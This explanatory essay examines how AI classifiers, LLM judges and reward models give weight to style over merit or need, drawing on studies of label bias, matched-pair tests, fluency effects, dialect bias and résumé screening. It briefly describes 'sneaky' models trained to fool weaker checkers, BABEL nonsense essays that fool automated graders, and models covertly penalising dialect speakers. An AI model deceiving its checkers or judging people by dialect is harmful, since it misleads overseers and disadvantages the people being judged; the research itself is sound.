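# How AI decisions reward presentation in place of merit or need

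## What decision models are meant to judge and what they see

Employers, public offices and clinics use AI systems to rank the people who write to them, and AI developers use such systems to grade the answers of other AI systems. The people who set these systems up want them to judge substance, such as who would do the job well, who needs help soonest or which answer is right. The systems receive a text or a form, and every text has a style as well as content. Researchers in several fields have found that changing the style can change the decision even when the content stays the same. It is harder to establish how often this happens, when it counts as a fault and whether developers can remove it.

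Suppose two people write to a benefits office in the same week. Each lost a job in March, owes two months' rent and has an eviction hearing on the 14th. One explains this in three clear paragraphs. The other sends a single line: "lost job march, rent 2 mnths behind, evicton cort 14th pls help". An official who phoned both would find the same hardship. The office uses a model to sort messages by urgency, and it ranks the second well below the first.

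The *target* of a decision is what the decision-maker wants it to track, in this case need. No model can observe need directly, so it works from a *proxy*, something observable used in place of the target. The court date is a good proxy for need. Correct spelling is a bad one, but it is just as observable, and a model may use it too. Spelling is part of *presentation*, the way a person puts a case, as opposed to the facts in it. A *label* is the past judgment or outcome that developers train a model to reproduce. For this office, it might be the priority that clerks gave each of last year's letters.

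The label a model is trained to predict is itself a proxy, so the model can go wrong before it reads anyone's letter. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, gives an example from British welfare. The government wanted an algorithm to flag fraudulent claims. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the department instead labelled claims by whether they contained an inaccuracy. This label treats honest mistakes the same as lies, and people who find forms difficult presumably make more of those mistakes. Other faults in a label are harder to spot. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) considers this kind of measurement error together with selection bias, unobserved factors, confounding and the effects of the decision itself. Because of those effects, a claimant who received an emergency payment and kept their flat may look in the records like someone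 who was never in much danger of losing it.

A model can therefore match its labels closely and still be wrong about what it is meant to judge. Coston points out that the usual accuracy tests will not reveal this, because they compare the model's output with the same faulty labels.

Four features of presentation recur in the research. *Format* is layout, such as headings, bullet points, bold type and paragraph breaks. *Fluency* is how smooth, standard and well phrased the language is; "I have fallen behind with my rent" and "im behind on rent" describe the same debt. *Completeness* is whether the writer has filled in every field and supplied every requested document. Someone who leaves "previous address" blank may be just as poor as someone who fills it in. *Visible effort* is any sign that the writer worked on the text, such as length, detail, or a cover letter that mentions the employer's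 newest product.

Presentation and fact are not always easy to separate. A missing bank statement is a gap in both the file and the evidence. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, an audit of three AI systems that decide what a bank should do about a customer's complaint, Priest (2026) had to separate the two and did so before running the main test. Priest classed vocabulary, grammar and politeness as delivery, which should not affect the remedy. Coherence and chronology were classed as structure, which matters only for handling the complaint. The evidence, the severity of the harm and the alleged bank error were classed as content, which should decide the remedy. Other people might class chronology differently, but any test of presentation requires a choice of this kind.

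### Merit, need and the quality of an answer

Good writing bears on different targets in different ways, so the same preference can be sound in one system and perverse in another.

Whether presentation is part of merit depends on the job. Writing clearly is part of being a good press officer but has little to do with welding. Even so, a careful application might be weak evidence that a welder is careful, which is a reason to give it some weight, though perhaps not much.

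Need is different, because good writing is no part of it. People in greater need may even write worse, since illness, exhaustion, poor schooling and a recent move to a new country can all damage a person's writing and can all accompany hardship. Priest raises a related worry about cleaning up complaints before a model decides them. The cleaned versions were less emotional, but distress can be a sign that a customer is vulnerable, and some regulators expect firms to recognise that. A benefits model that marks down poor writing may be ignoring evidence of need or counting it against the applicant.

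Clarity is part of an answer's quality, though it is never part of a person's need, because someone who asks a chatbot a question wants to understand the reply as well as get a correct one. This makes it hard to say when a preference for tidy answers is a bias. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses Compar:IA, a French site that collects users' votes on the answers of language models. Bold type and varied vocabulary were the features most consistently associated with votes. The paper leaves open whether these associations reflect bias, answer quality or both, and proposes an experiment that would vary the presentation at random while holding the content fixed. Bias is easier to identify when only correctness is being judged, which is narrower than quality, because bold type has no effect on whether a sum is right.

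### Easy to read and easy to check

People call a text clear when it is easy to take in, but also when they can tell whether it is true. *Legibility* is how easily a reader or a machine can take in a case, and *checkability* is how easily someone can verify its claims. The two often occur together, so they are easy to confuse. But "I have been under considerable financial pressure for some time" is legible and contains nothing an official can verify. With two telephone calls, an official could check the misspelled line about the rent and the hearing, even though it is unpleasant to read.

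The four colour theorem holds that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Alfred Kempe published a widely acclaimed proof in 1879. He supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and took the smallest of them, which must contain a country with at most five neighbours. He removed that country, coloured the rest with four colours, and then swapped colours among the neighbours until one of the four became free for the missing country. The argument is easy to follow, but the swapping, which works when the country has four neighbours, can fail when it has five. Percy Heawood exposed the flaw in 1890. Gonthier remarks in *Formal Proof* that the Royal Society took ten years to realise the mistake.

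The proof that finally succeeded, by Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken in 1976, was very clumsy. A computer worked for more than a thousand hours on 1,834 configurations, and people had to check over 400 pages of microfiche by hand. Readers found errors in the manual part, but Appel and Haken repaired them and the theorem stood. In 2005 Gonthier and Benjamin Werner put a proof of it into Coq, a program that checks every logical step, so a sceptic now has to trust only Coq's core. This made the proof far easier to check, though hardly easier to read.

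AI graders face both kinds of case. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts score 435 model-written solutions to competition problems on a scale from 0 to 7, then tested language models as graders. One solution, to a 2022 Putnam competition problem, relied on an inequality that fails in some cases. OpenAI's o3 model, grading without any reference material, judged the proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7. Given a reference solution and a marking scheme, o3 found the flaw and gave the proof 1. Of the twenty solutions on which these two ways of grading disagreed most, 80% combined sophisticated presentation with fundamental logical errors.

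The AI grader also made the opposite mistake, even when it had the reference material. Some solutions began with a wrong approach, abandoned it and then gave a valid proof. The human experts graded the final argument, while the AI grader heavily penalized the false start. These models date from 2025, and stronger ones now exist, but *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports similar leniency in later AI graders, which rarely gave a zero to coherent mathematics, even when it was irrelevant to the problem.

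AI researchers use the word "legibility" in both senses. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies it to reasoning that is clear and easy to check, but its formal definition covers only checking. A weaker model acting as checker must accept the correct solutions and reject every incorrect one, including those that a "sneaky" model wrote to fool it. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to reach correct answers to school mathematics problems, it became accurate, but people working under a time limit found its solutions difficult to evaluate. Training it for checkability as well restored much of the clarity but reduced accuracy somewhat.

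That cost may not be necessary. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained one model to solve problems and another to translate its solutions into a form that a small checker could verify, without changing the answers. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%. A single model that had to learn both skills at once got 22.3%, although Kim and Lee say it may have done worse because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They did not test human readers, so the result applies only to checking by machine. It suggests that developers can train correctness and checkability separately. A decision-maker who wants reliable judgments has good reason to ask for checkable claims, and much less reason to reward smoothly written ones.

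### The kinds of system that decide

A *classifier* trained on past decisions learns to imitate them. Developers collect old cases labelled with the decisions made, and a program adjusts a large set of numerical weights until its output matches the labels as often as possible. Nobody has to define need or merit. If the clerks at the benefits office tended to move neat letters up the pile, the classifier will give weight to neatness because it helps predict what the clerks did. Coston describes one such algorithm at St George's Medical School. It had learned from earlier admissions decisions to screen out women and racial minorities, and the school withdrew it.

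An *LLM judge* is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, used to score or compare texts. It may get only written instructions and no past cases. Priest prints the full instructions for two of the audited systems, both OpenAI models. They describe the model as a fair and impartial assessor, define three possible outcomes (no action, a correction without money, and a payment) and require it to judge each complaint "on its merits". They don't mention spelling or tone, so if such a judge favours good grammar, the preference must come from the model's earlier training, and deleting a line from the prompt will not remove it. The prompt does include information about past practice, because it states that the three outcomes occur 66%, 31% and 3% of the time. Those figures come from what firms reported doing, and nobody had checked whether the firms were right.

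A *reward model* learns from comparisons. People, or other models, look at two answers to the same question and pick the better one. From many such choices the reward model learns to give each answer a score, and developers then use the scores to train another model. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B:

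P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the further A's score rises above B's, the closer the probability comes to 1.

Suppose a reward model gives two equally good answers 2.0 each for substance, then adds 0.4 to one for being tidier. The tidier answer wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 60% of the time. The same bonus can also reduce the advantage of a better answer. An answer that is better by 1.0 should win 73% of its comparisons, but if its rival has the style bonus, the lead shrinks to 0.6 and the win rate falls to about 65%.

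Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions therefore fit the same set of comparisons, and that a feature with no real bearing on quality can be indistinguishable from one that matters. If raters chose the tidier answer 60% of the time, they may have liked tidiness for its own sake, or the tidier answers may have been slightly better. The formula gives a score difference of 0.4 in both cases. More comparisons of the same kind would make that number more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

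### Matched pairs and the two kinds of validity

A researcher can test whether presentation affects a decision by rewriting one case so that only the presentation changes, submitting both versions and comparing the results. This is a *matched-pair test*, and the share of decisions that change is the *flip rate*. For the benefits office, the researcher would rewrite the misspelled line as three clear paragraphs, with no new facts, and see whether its rank changes. The researcher doesn't need to know the right decision, because it is the same for both versions.

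Priest ran such a test on a large scale. Two language models, instructed to preserve every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles that combined different ages, places, education levels and social classes. In the final round of 1,000 complaints, two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. The average gap between groups of styles was much smaller, at most half a percentage point, because most of the changes in decisions went in both directions and cancelled out.

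Flips can also line up. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), AI reviewers read scientific papers in a confident and a hesitant version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version in 21.0% of reviews and only the hesitant one in 2.8%. The flip rate is the sum of the two figures, nearly 24%, and the gap between them shows which way the reviewer leans. (A hedge can carry real information about how strong the evidence is, so one may doubt whether these pairs matched perfectly.)

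Such tests have two weak points. First, a system may change its decision even when the text stays the same. When Priest gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini identical complaints again on a later day, it chose a different one of the three outcomes in 2.8% of cases. Researchers need to measure this background rate before they can interpret a flip rate of a few per cent. Second, rewriting can change the facts. Two other AI models checked a sample of Priest's rewrites and flagged material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of them. For GPT-4o-mini, flips were almost as common among the rewrites that passed the check, so altered facts were probably not the main cause of that model's flips.

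A low flip rate is not enough to make a good judge, since a model that gave every letter the same rank would never flip. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, distinguishes *criterion validity*, which requires relevant facts to change the decision, from *discriminant validity*, which requires that irrelevant facts not change it. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines both precisely for hiring. A valid screener prefers a candidate who has every relevant qualification that another has and at least one more, and it treats candidates with the same relevant qualifications as equal.

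Coston uses a looser version of discriminant validity, in which an algorithm must predict the intended outcome better than it predicts a forbidden one. This version allows for traits that go together in the population, as depression and anxiety do, since even a sound measure of one will partly predict the other. Fluency and merit may also go together, so a fair screener's scores might well rise with fluency across a thousand applicants. But the scores should not rise with fluency within a pair matched on merit, unless the job calls for good writing.

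Priest tested the other requirement by having GPT-4o-mini edit the facts of 200 complaints while changing the wording and tone as little as possible. One edit added a documented bank error with a loss in dollars. Another recast the problem as the customer's own mistake or something they had agreed to. The gap in the systems' decisions between these two versions was 49 to 387 times the largest average gap between styles. All three systems plainly respond to facts, but the ratio slightly overstates how much more they respond to facts than to style, because its denominator is an average in which flips in opposite directions cancel out.

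## Why a model gives weight to presentation and when it should

A model that responds mainly to facts can still give some weight to presentation, for at least four reasons. Good presentation may correlate with merit or need, in which case any model that predicts well will use it. Presentation may have swayed the people whose past decisions serve as labels. Those people may have followed up only the well-presented cases, so the records have no outcomes for the rest. A general language model may also have learned associations with presentation from its training text. Several of these causes can operate at once, and they need different remedies. For instance, reading the facts better addresses the first cause but does little about biased labels.

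### When good presentation predicts merit

Suppose an employer wants to estimate each applicant's merit, q, on a scale where the average is 0 and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 1. The model reads the substance of an application, such as past jobs and qualifications, but reads it imperfectly. Its reading is x = q + error, and the error also has variance 1, so half the variation in x is noise. The model also sees polish:

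p = 0.5q + r

Here r is access to help, such as a friend who edits, a careers service, or schooling in the employer's language. It has a variance of 0.75 and no connection with merit.

Polish is a real clue in this example, though a weak one. Doubling it gives 2p = q + 2r, which is an estimate of merit with an error variance of 3. The best linear estimate weights each clue by the inverse of its error variance, so the substance counts 1 and doubled polish counts 1/3. The knowledge that merit itself varies with variance 1 counts as another 1 and pulls every estimate towards the average. Dividing by the total, 7/3, and converting doubled polish back to p gives:

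estimate of q = 0.43x + 0.29p

The average squared error is 0.43, compared with 0.50 for the best estimate from substance alone. The employer therefore gains by using polish, but this puts able applicants with little help at a disadvantage. If two applicants have equal merit, but one had average help and the other had help one standard deviation (0.87) below average, the second scores 0.25 lower on average.

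Polish deserves more weight when the model reads everything else less accurately. If the error variance of x rises from 1 to 3, the weight on polish rises to 0.40. If the model reads the substance without error, the weight falls to 0, because polish can then add only noise. A style effect in a matched-pair test may therefore be partly due to the model reading the substance poorly.

Current models still misread substance, though less than they used to. When Castleman and colleagues tested models on pairs of résumés with one clearly better candidate, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, picked that candidate in 96% of pairs, and several other models did worse. Larger and newer models generally made fewer mistakes. As models get better at reading substance, this reason for using polish gets weaker.

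### When the labels favour presentation

Now suppose the labels are ratings by recruiters who like polish for its own sake, and each rating equals q + 0.5p. A model trained on these ratings gives polish a weight of 0.79, which is the 0.29 it deserves as evidence plus the 0.5 the recruiters added. Better reading can remove the 0.29, but the 0.5 stays because polish helps predict the recruiters' ratings.

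The table compares the possibilities. Its last column shows how far a person's score falls, on average, when their access to help is one standard deviation below the mean and their merit is unchanged.

| Labels | What the model sees | Weight on substance | Weight on polish | Squared error about merit | Loss from having little help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit | Substance with error, polish | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
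| Merit | Substance with error only | 0.50 | none | 0.50 | 0 |
| Merit | Substance without error, polish | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Merit + 0.5 × polish | Substance with error, polish | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Merit + 0.5 × polish | Substance with error only | 0.63 | none | 0.53 | 0 |
| Merit + 0.5 × polish | Substance without error, polish | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

Biased labels also hurt the employer. They raise the squared error to 0.68, and hiding polish from the model would lower it to 0.53. With accurate labels, hiding polish makes the employer's estimates worse. In this example, the model should see polish unless the recruiters' bonus for it exceeds the break-even point of 0.29 per unit.

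Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove a general version of this. Extra inputs generally don't hurt a model's predictions of the label, but they can make its predictions of the target worse. Developers often overlook this and give a model every available input, on the theory that more information can't hurt. The paper shows that, in simple linear cases, dropping an input is sure to help if, among cases alike in every other input, it rises with the label while falling with the target, does the reverse, or has no relation to the target. The polish example doesn't meet this condition, because polish does rise with merit. Hiding polish helps there only because the recruiters' taste for it is so strong.

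Squared error also makes hiding polish look more useful than it would be to an employer who only wants a ranking. With the biased labels, the correlation between score and merit is about 0.71 whether or not the model sees polish. But a single accuracy figure doesn't show which applicants are misjudged. When the model sees polish, its mistakes fall more heavily on people without help, whereas with polish hidden they come from misreading and fall more or less at random.

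A developer also cannot tell from the labels alone whether polish improves performance or recruiters overvalue it. If good writing improved performance in a job by 0.5 for each unit of polish, accurate records from that job would look exactly like the ratings of recruiters who overvalue polish by the same amount. Lamparth and colleagues showed that preferences between AI answers have the same ambiguity. To resolve it, developers need something more, such as an experiment, a set of labels they can trust or an assumption about what stays the same across settings.

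### How ease and effort sway human readers

Psychologists have two explanations for why recruiters and clerks might reward presentation for its own sake. One is *processing fluency*, the ease with which someone takes in a text, which readers may mistake for a virtue of the writer. The other is the *effort heuristic*, the habit of judging something's quality by how much work seems to have gone into it.

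The best-known experiments on fluency and writing are in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006). Of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% admitted using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. To test whether this works, Oppenheimer had 71 students each read an excerpt from a personal statement for graduate study in English. Some read the original. Others read a moderately complex version, with every third noun, verb or adjective replaced by its longest synonym in a thesaurus, or a highly complex version, with all of them replaced. The students decided whether to admit the writer and rated how sure they were, and the two answers were combined into a score from −7 to 7. The original versions averaged 0.67, the moderately complex ones −0.17 and the highly complex ones −2.1.

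Swapping words by rule can produce bad prose, so the students may have been marking down real faults. Oppenheimer tried to avoid this in two further experiments. In the first, 39 students read a paragraph of Descartes in one of two published translations and rated the author's intelligence out of 7. Those who knew it was Descartes gave 6.5 for the simpler version and 5.6 for the harder one, while those who didn't gave 4.7 and 4.0. In the second, he replaced the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones, again by rule, and 85 readers rated its author 4.80, compared with 4.26 for the original.

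A fourth experiment changed only the font. Fifty-one students read the same statement in Times New Roman or an ornate italic, and rated the writer's intelligence at 4.50 in the first and 4.04 in the second. The instructions used the same font as the statement, so that readers would not blame the applicant for it. In the last experiment, with 27 students, the hard-to-read copies were faded because the printer was low on toner, and they scored higher than the clear ones, at 5.0 against 4.0. Oppenheimer suggests that people overcorrect when they can see that a text is hard to read for an irrelevant reason. If so, a clerk who blames the scanner for a smudged form might favour it.

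The statistical evidence is weaker than this pattern suggests. Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05, meaning that if the wording had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear less than one time in twenty. Oppenheimer reports that the first two experiments met this standard, but the published test statistics for their main results give p-values of about 0.09 and 0.06. The third experiment's p-value is almost exactly 0.05, and the fourth meets the standard only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication.

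Some related findings have failed to replicate. Alter and Oppenheimer (2008) reported a significant difference in *Effects of Fluency on Psychological Distance and Mental Construal*, but a large replication project in 2015 found none. The claim that hard-to-read fonts make people reason better failed in 16 pooled replications and again in the Many Labs 2 project, as Collins describes in *The study that just won't die*. These experiments measured other things, so they don't refute the results on essays, but the failed replications are a reason to distrust small fluency studies.

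In *Fluency shapes evaluations*, Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) review research on faces, brand names, repeated pictures and many other subjects, and conclude that people usually rate things higher when they are easy to process. They add that beliefs and goals can reverse the effect. For example, readers may take easy prose as a sign of a skilled writer or of an unintelligent one, and may resent a clear message from a political party they oppose.

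Readers can also dislike a feature that is evidence of ability. Oppenheimer cites earlier research in which students who used more long words scored higher on the SAT, the American admissions test. Readers who mark down long words would then be penalising weak evidence of ability. If the same held among applicants who were alike in other respects, word length would meet Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' condition for dropping an input.

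The experiments on effort have a similar record. In *The effort heuristic* (2004), Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues told some readers of a poem that it took 4 hours to write and others that it took 18. The 18-hour group rated it higher and thought it worth more money. In another experiment, people compared two paintings, one said to have taken 4 hours and the other 26, and tended to prefer whichever was said to have taken longer. Self-described art experts relied on the hours about as much as novices did. A third experiment showed people sharp or blurred photographs of medieval armour and told them it took 15 or 110 hours to make. The hours mattered more when the photograph was blurred. This matches the worked example, where polish gets more weight as the reading of substance gets worse.

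Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the poem and painting experiments. The painting result held, but the poem result failed at the first attempt and was mixed in a revised one. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, found that what people inferred about quality from effort depended on whether they had been prompted with the idea that good art takes effort or that it takes talent. For everyday creative work, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, report an "effort-derogation effect", in which effort counts against the product.

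More effort doesn't always produce better work, either. In *Work More, Then Feel More*, people who had to work harder on an advertising slogan rated their own slogans at 4.84 out of 7, compared with 3.95 for those who didn't have to work as hard. Twenty-four independent judges rated the two sets almost the same, at 2.54 and 2.48.

None of these readers was awarding benefits or hiring anyone. In the experiments on art, the researchers stated how long the work took, whereas a recruiter has to guess from a cover letter how long the applicant spent on it. The studies make it plausible that human labels reward presentation, but they can't establish the size of the effect in a particular set of labels, or even guarantee its direction. A developer would have to measure that, for example by giving the same labellers versions of a case that differ only in presentation.

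### A label that recorded care in place of illness

A label can also be wrong when it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of a person. The best-documented example comes from American hospitals, which use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes meant to give people with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The developers of one widely used algorithm trained it to predict each patient's future health costs because they assumed that sicker people cost more.

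Sicker people cost more if they get treated, but a sick person who rarely sees a doctor costs little and so looks healthy when judged by cost. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019) compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had on average 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

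The algorithm did its assigned task well. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that such models predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, so a test against the cost label would have shown no problem. It also offers a method for using a small sample to choose between possible labels, in this case 1,024 patients, or 3% of the data.

The most direct remedy is a better label. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted cost with predicted chronic illness, and this new label removed most of the bias on one measure.

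Using a synthetic version of the same data, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues kept cost as the label but removed past costs and demographic details from the inputs, reducing their number from 150 to 128. The smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, however many places the programme had. Using it would also have enrolled more Black patients. Removing inputs can evidently help when no better label is available.

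The same mechanism could operate in the benefits office. Suppose past awards depended on both need and how well the claimant wrote. Of two people with the same record of awards, the worse writer was probably in greater need, because need had to make up for the weaker writing. A model that correctly predicts the next award will still rank the worse writer lower, despite that person's probably greater need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues argue similarly that, of two people with the same arrest record, the one from the more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again.

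### Cases that nobody followed up

Every patient in the hospital data had a cost, however misleading. The benefits office may hold no outcome at all for a claimant whose letter nobody followed up. (Developers create a similar gap when they pick out urgent messages by key words and so miss people who describe an emergency in other terms.)

What a model learns from such records depends on how its developers treat the gaps. If they count every neglected letter as a case without need, the model learns to associate bad writing with a lack of need, although nobody checked whether those writers needed help. If they leave those letters out, the model must extrapolate from the well-written ones. The error can also go in the other direction. If an employer interviewed scruffy applicants only when a trusted colleague had recommended them, the scruffy applicants who got jobs would be unusually good,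 and a model trained on their performance might favour scruffiness.

More data of the same kind won't fix this. The office would have to follow up some badly presented cases, preferably a random sample, and record what it found.

### What a language model brings with it

An LLM judge's preference for polished writing may come from its training text, which includes edited books and journals as well as hurried posts. If careful prose in that text is more often accurate or praised, a model can learn that association as it learns to predict text. Later training on which answers people prefer may strengthen it.

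Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues found a link of this sort in published writing. In *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, they examined 299 studies that other researchers had tried to repeat. The wording of the original paper helped predict whether the result would hold up, even after they allowed for the study's design and results, its authors and the replication effort. This suggests that there is a connection for a language model to learn, though it doesn't prove that any model uses it. The trouble may come when a model applies the connection to people for whom it doesn't hold. For example, transparent wording may be a fair sign that a social scientist's research is careful without being a sign that a tenant is in hardship.

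### The argument for using presentation

Someone who runs one of these systems might defend the weight it gives to presentation on three grounds, each partly true: presentation predicts the target, it is easy to measure, and clear writing reflects clear thinking.

Research on replication indicates that presentation does predict some things, and in the worked example it reduced the employer's error from 0.50 to 0.43. But giving weight to presentation is defensible only if it predicts the target, not just the label, and improves on a prediction made from the facts alone. Castleman and colleagues point out that past hires and human ratings are a poor standard for résumé screeners because the people who made those decisions had biases too. Even when presentation meets both conditions, the employer benefits at the expense of applicants who have merit but no help with their applications. Presentation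 can also become less predictive once applicants have software that will polish any letter.

The argument that judging by presentation saves time is strongest for human readers. A recruiter with 200 applications and one afternoon can't phone every former employer, but can glance at a layout in a second. A language model processes the whole text anyway, so much of this saving disappears. Verifying the facts still takes a lot of work, and polish doesn't verify them. Often the office would do better to work on reading the facts more accurately. In the worked example, a second reading of the substance with independent errors would cut the squared error to 0.33 without using polish. Two runs of the same model would probably repeat many of each other's mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Rewarding polish can also just shift work to the claimant, who spends an evening finding someone to edit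 the letter while the office saves a few minutes.

The claim that clear writing reflects clear thinking is most convincing for the order and coherence of an argument, because a person who can explain which event led to which has presumably understood them. It is much less convincing for spelling and not at all for print quality, though readers may experience all of these as ease of reading. The claim also holds only if the person being judged wrote the text, in a language they know well. Even then, an argument can be clear but wrong, like Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem.

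A model should still give weight to presentation when it is part of the target, meaning what the model is supposed to assess. Otherwise, presentation can serve as a stopgap where the substance is hard to assess, provided someone has confirmed, using labels they trust, that it predicts the target among the people concerned. How much weight is tolerable then depends on how much harm a mistake would do and to whom.

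### Four decisions

Good writing is a large part of a copy editor's job, so a screener should count misplaced commas against an applicant for that job. A supervised editing test is better evidence than the application letter, though, because a friend or a program may have corrected the letter. A handsome layout probably comes from a template and deserves little credit.

In a warehouse worker's application, correct commas are at best indirect evidence of carefulness. A forklift licence, a record of turning up for shifts and a former supervisor's opinion are directly relevant to the work, and once the employer has them, polished writing can add little. If the job involves writing safety reports, the employer can test applicants on that. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues advise particular caution with inputs that have no obvious bearing on the risk being predicted, since these often improve predictions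 of the target only slightly and may make them worse.

An asylum officer has to decide whether a person has a well-founded fear of persecution. A lawyer, a volunteer or an interpreter may have written the account, so its fluency is better evidence of the help the applicant had than of the danger at home. If polish in the worked example rose by only 0.1 instead of 0.5 for each unit of the target, with its total variance unchanged, the weight it deserved would drop from 0.29 to 0.05. The right weight could even be negative if the people who have suffered most give the most disordered accounts. Coherence is harder to classify, because contradictions can come from a false story but also from trauma or bad translation. An officer can ask about a contradiction at interview, which is fairer than letting a model lower the score. A wrongful refusal may send someone back to prison or worse, so a small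 average gain in accuracy would be a poor reason to use fluency here.

A reader with enough skill and time can determine whether a mathematical proof is correct. A proof checker such as Coq can do this almost without error, and when one is used, presentation should get no weight. Most proofs never go through such a checker, and a journal editor with forty submissions has to choose which to read first. Clear definitions and a sensible outline are reasonable grounds for that choice, as long as the editor decides whether to accept a paper only after its proof has been checked. The editor may also ask the author to rewrite an unreadable proof, without treating the bad prose as evidence of a mistake.

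## Fluent and polished language in essays and job applications

The first programs that marked essays relied on presentation by design. In the 1960s the American educational psychologist Ellis Page built Project Essay Grade. Page used the word "trins", short for intrinsic variables, for the qualities a teacher looks for, such as good diction. Computers of the time could not detect them, so the program counted "proxes", approximations such as the length of the essay and the number of commas. It gave each prox whatever weight best reproduced the marks of human graders, and its marks matched a teacher's about as well as two teachers' marks matched each other.

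Later programs measured more features of an essay, but most were still surface features. E-rater, the Educational Testing Service (ETS) program, counts grammar and spelling errors, measures word length and rarity, and estimates how many parts the argument has. It also compares the essay's vocabulary with that of high-scoring essays on the same question, but it doesn't check whether anything in the essay is true.

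In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built a program to exploit automated essay grading. Their BABEL generator takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical nonsense full of long words. One essay about privacy began, "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent." The commercial grader MY Access! gave it 5.4 out of 6. Another grader, e-rater, also gave high marks to BABEL essays that Perelman sent to a practice service for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate study.

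ETS replied that a person also reads each essay in the real examination, and its researchers developed a filter that recognises BABEL's output but leaves e-rater's weights unchanged. Test makers have also argued that a student who could deliberately satisfy every measure would be writing well. This is a fair argument for a student working alone in an examination hall, but it fails when a program can do the writing.

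Large language models also have associations with style, though they don't work from a list of counts. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave models pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English ("I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream") and the other in standard American English ("I am so happy..."). The models, which included GPT-4, matched the African American English speakers with less prestigious jobs. In invented criminal trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted 68.7% of African American English speakers and 62.1% of standard American English speakers. The newer models mostly described Black people favourably when asked about them directly, so a test that named race would have missed the problem.

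Newer models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found that every model tested linked dialect speakers with negative adjectives and made decisions about them that reflected this association. In that study, telling a model that someone spoke a dialect increased the bias more than giving it text written in the dialect.

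### How well screeners recognise the better candidate

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, found that employers use automated recruitment mainly for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate or early-career roles. They tend to use it early, before anyone has spoken to the applicant. A new graduate's CV contains little substance for a model to assess. In the previous section's worked example, polish deserves the most weight when the model measures substance poorly, so style may matter most for these applicants.

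How much style matters depends partly on how well models read qualifications. Castleman and colleagues measured this by constructing résumés with a known order of merit. They collected 186 job advertisements and had a language model list the required and preferred qualifications in each. A model then wrote a base résumé that met every requirement and nothing more. They created weaker candidates by deleting one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger ones by adding preferred qualifications. To make equally qualified pairs, they reworded a résumé without changing the qualifications and gave the two copies different signals of race and gender, such as a name or an award from a professional association.

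The screeners could choose either candidate or decline to choose. The table shows some of the models. The ranges cover results from two sets of résumés, one written by Claude Sonnet 4 and the other by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model | Chose the better candidate, one qualification apart | Chose the better candidate, three qualifications apart | Declined to choose between equals (software engineers) |
|---|---|---|---|
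| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

For most models, at least four-fifths of the mistakes on unequal pairs were refusals to choose, which is safer than picking the worse candidate if a person then looks at the case. But a model that often refuses can look better in the last column than it is. Llama 3.3 70B declined to choose between equals 96% of the time, but it declined in about a quarter of the software engineering pairs that had a right answer. Llama 3.1 8B had the opposite problem and nearly always picked someone.

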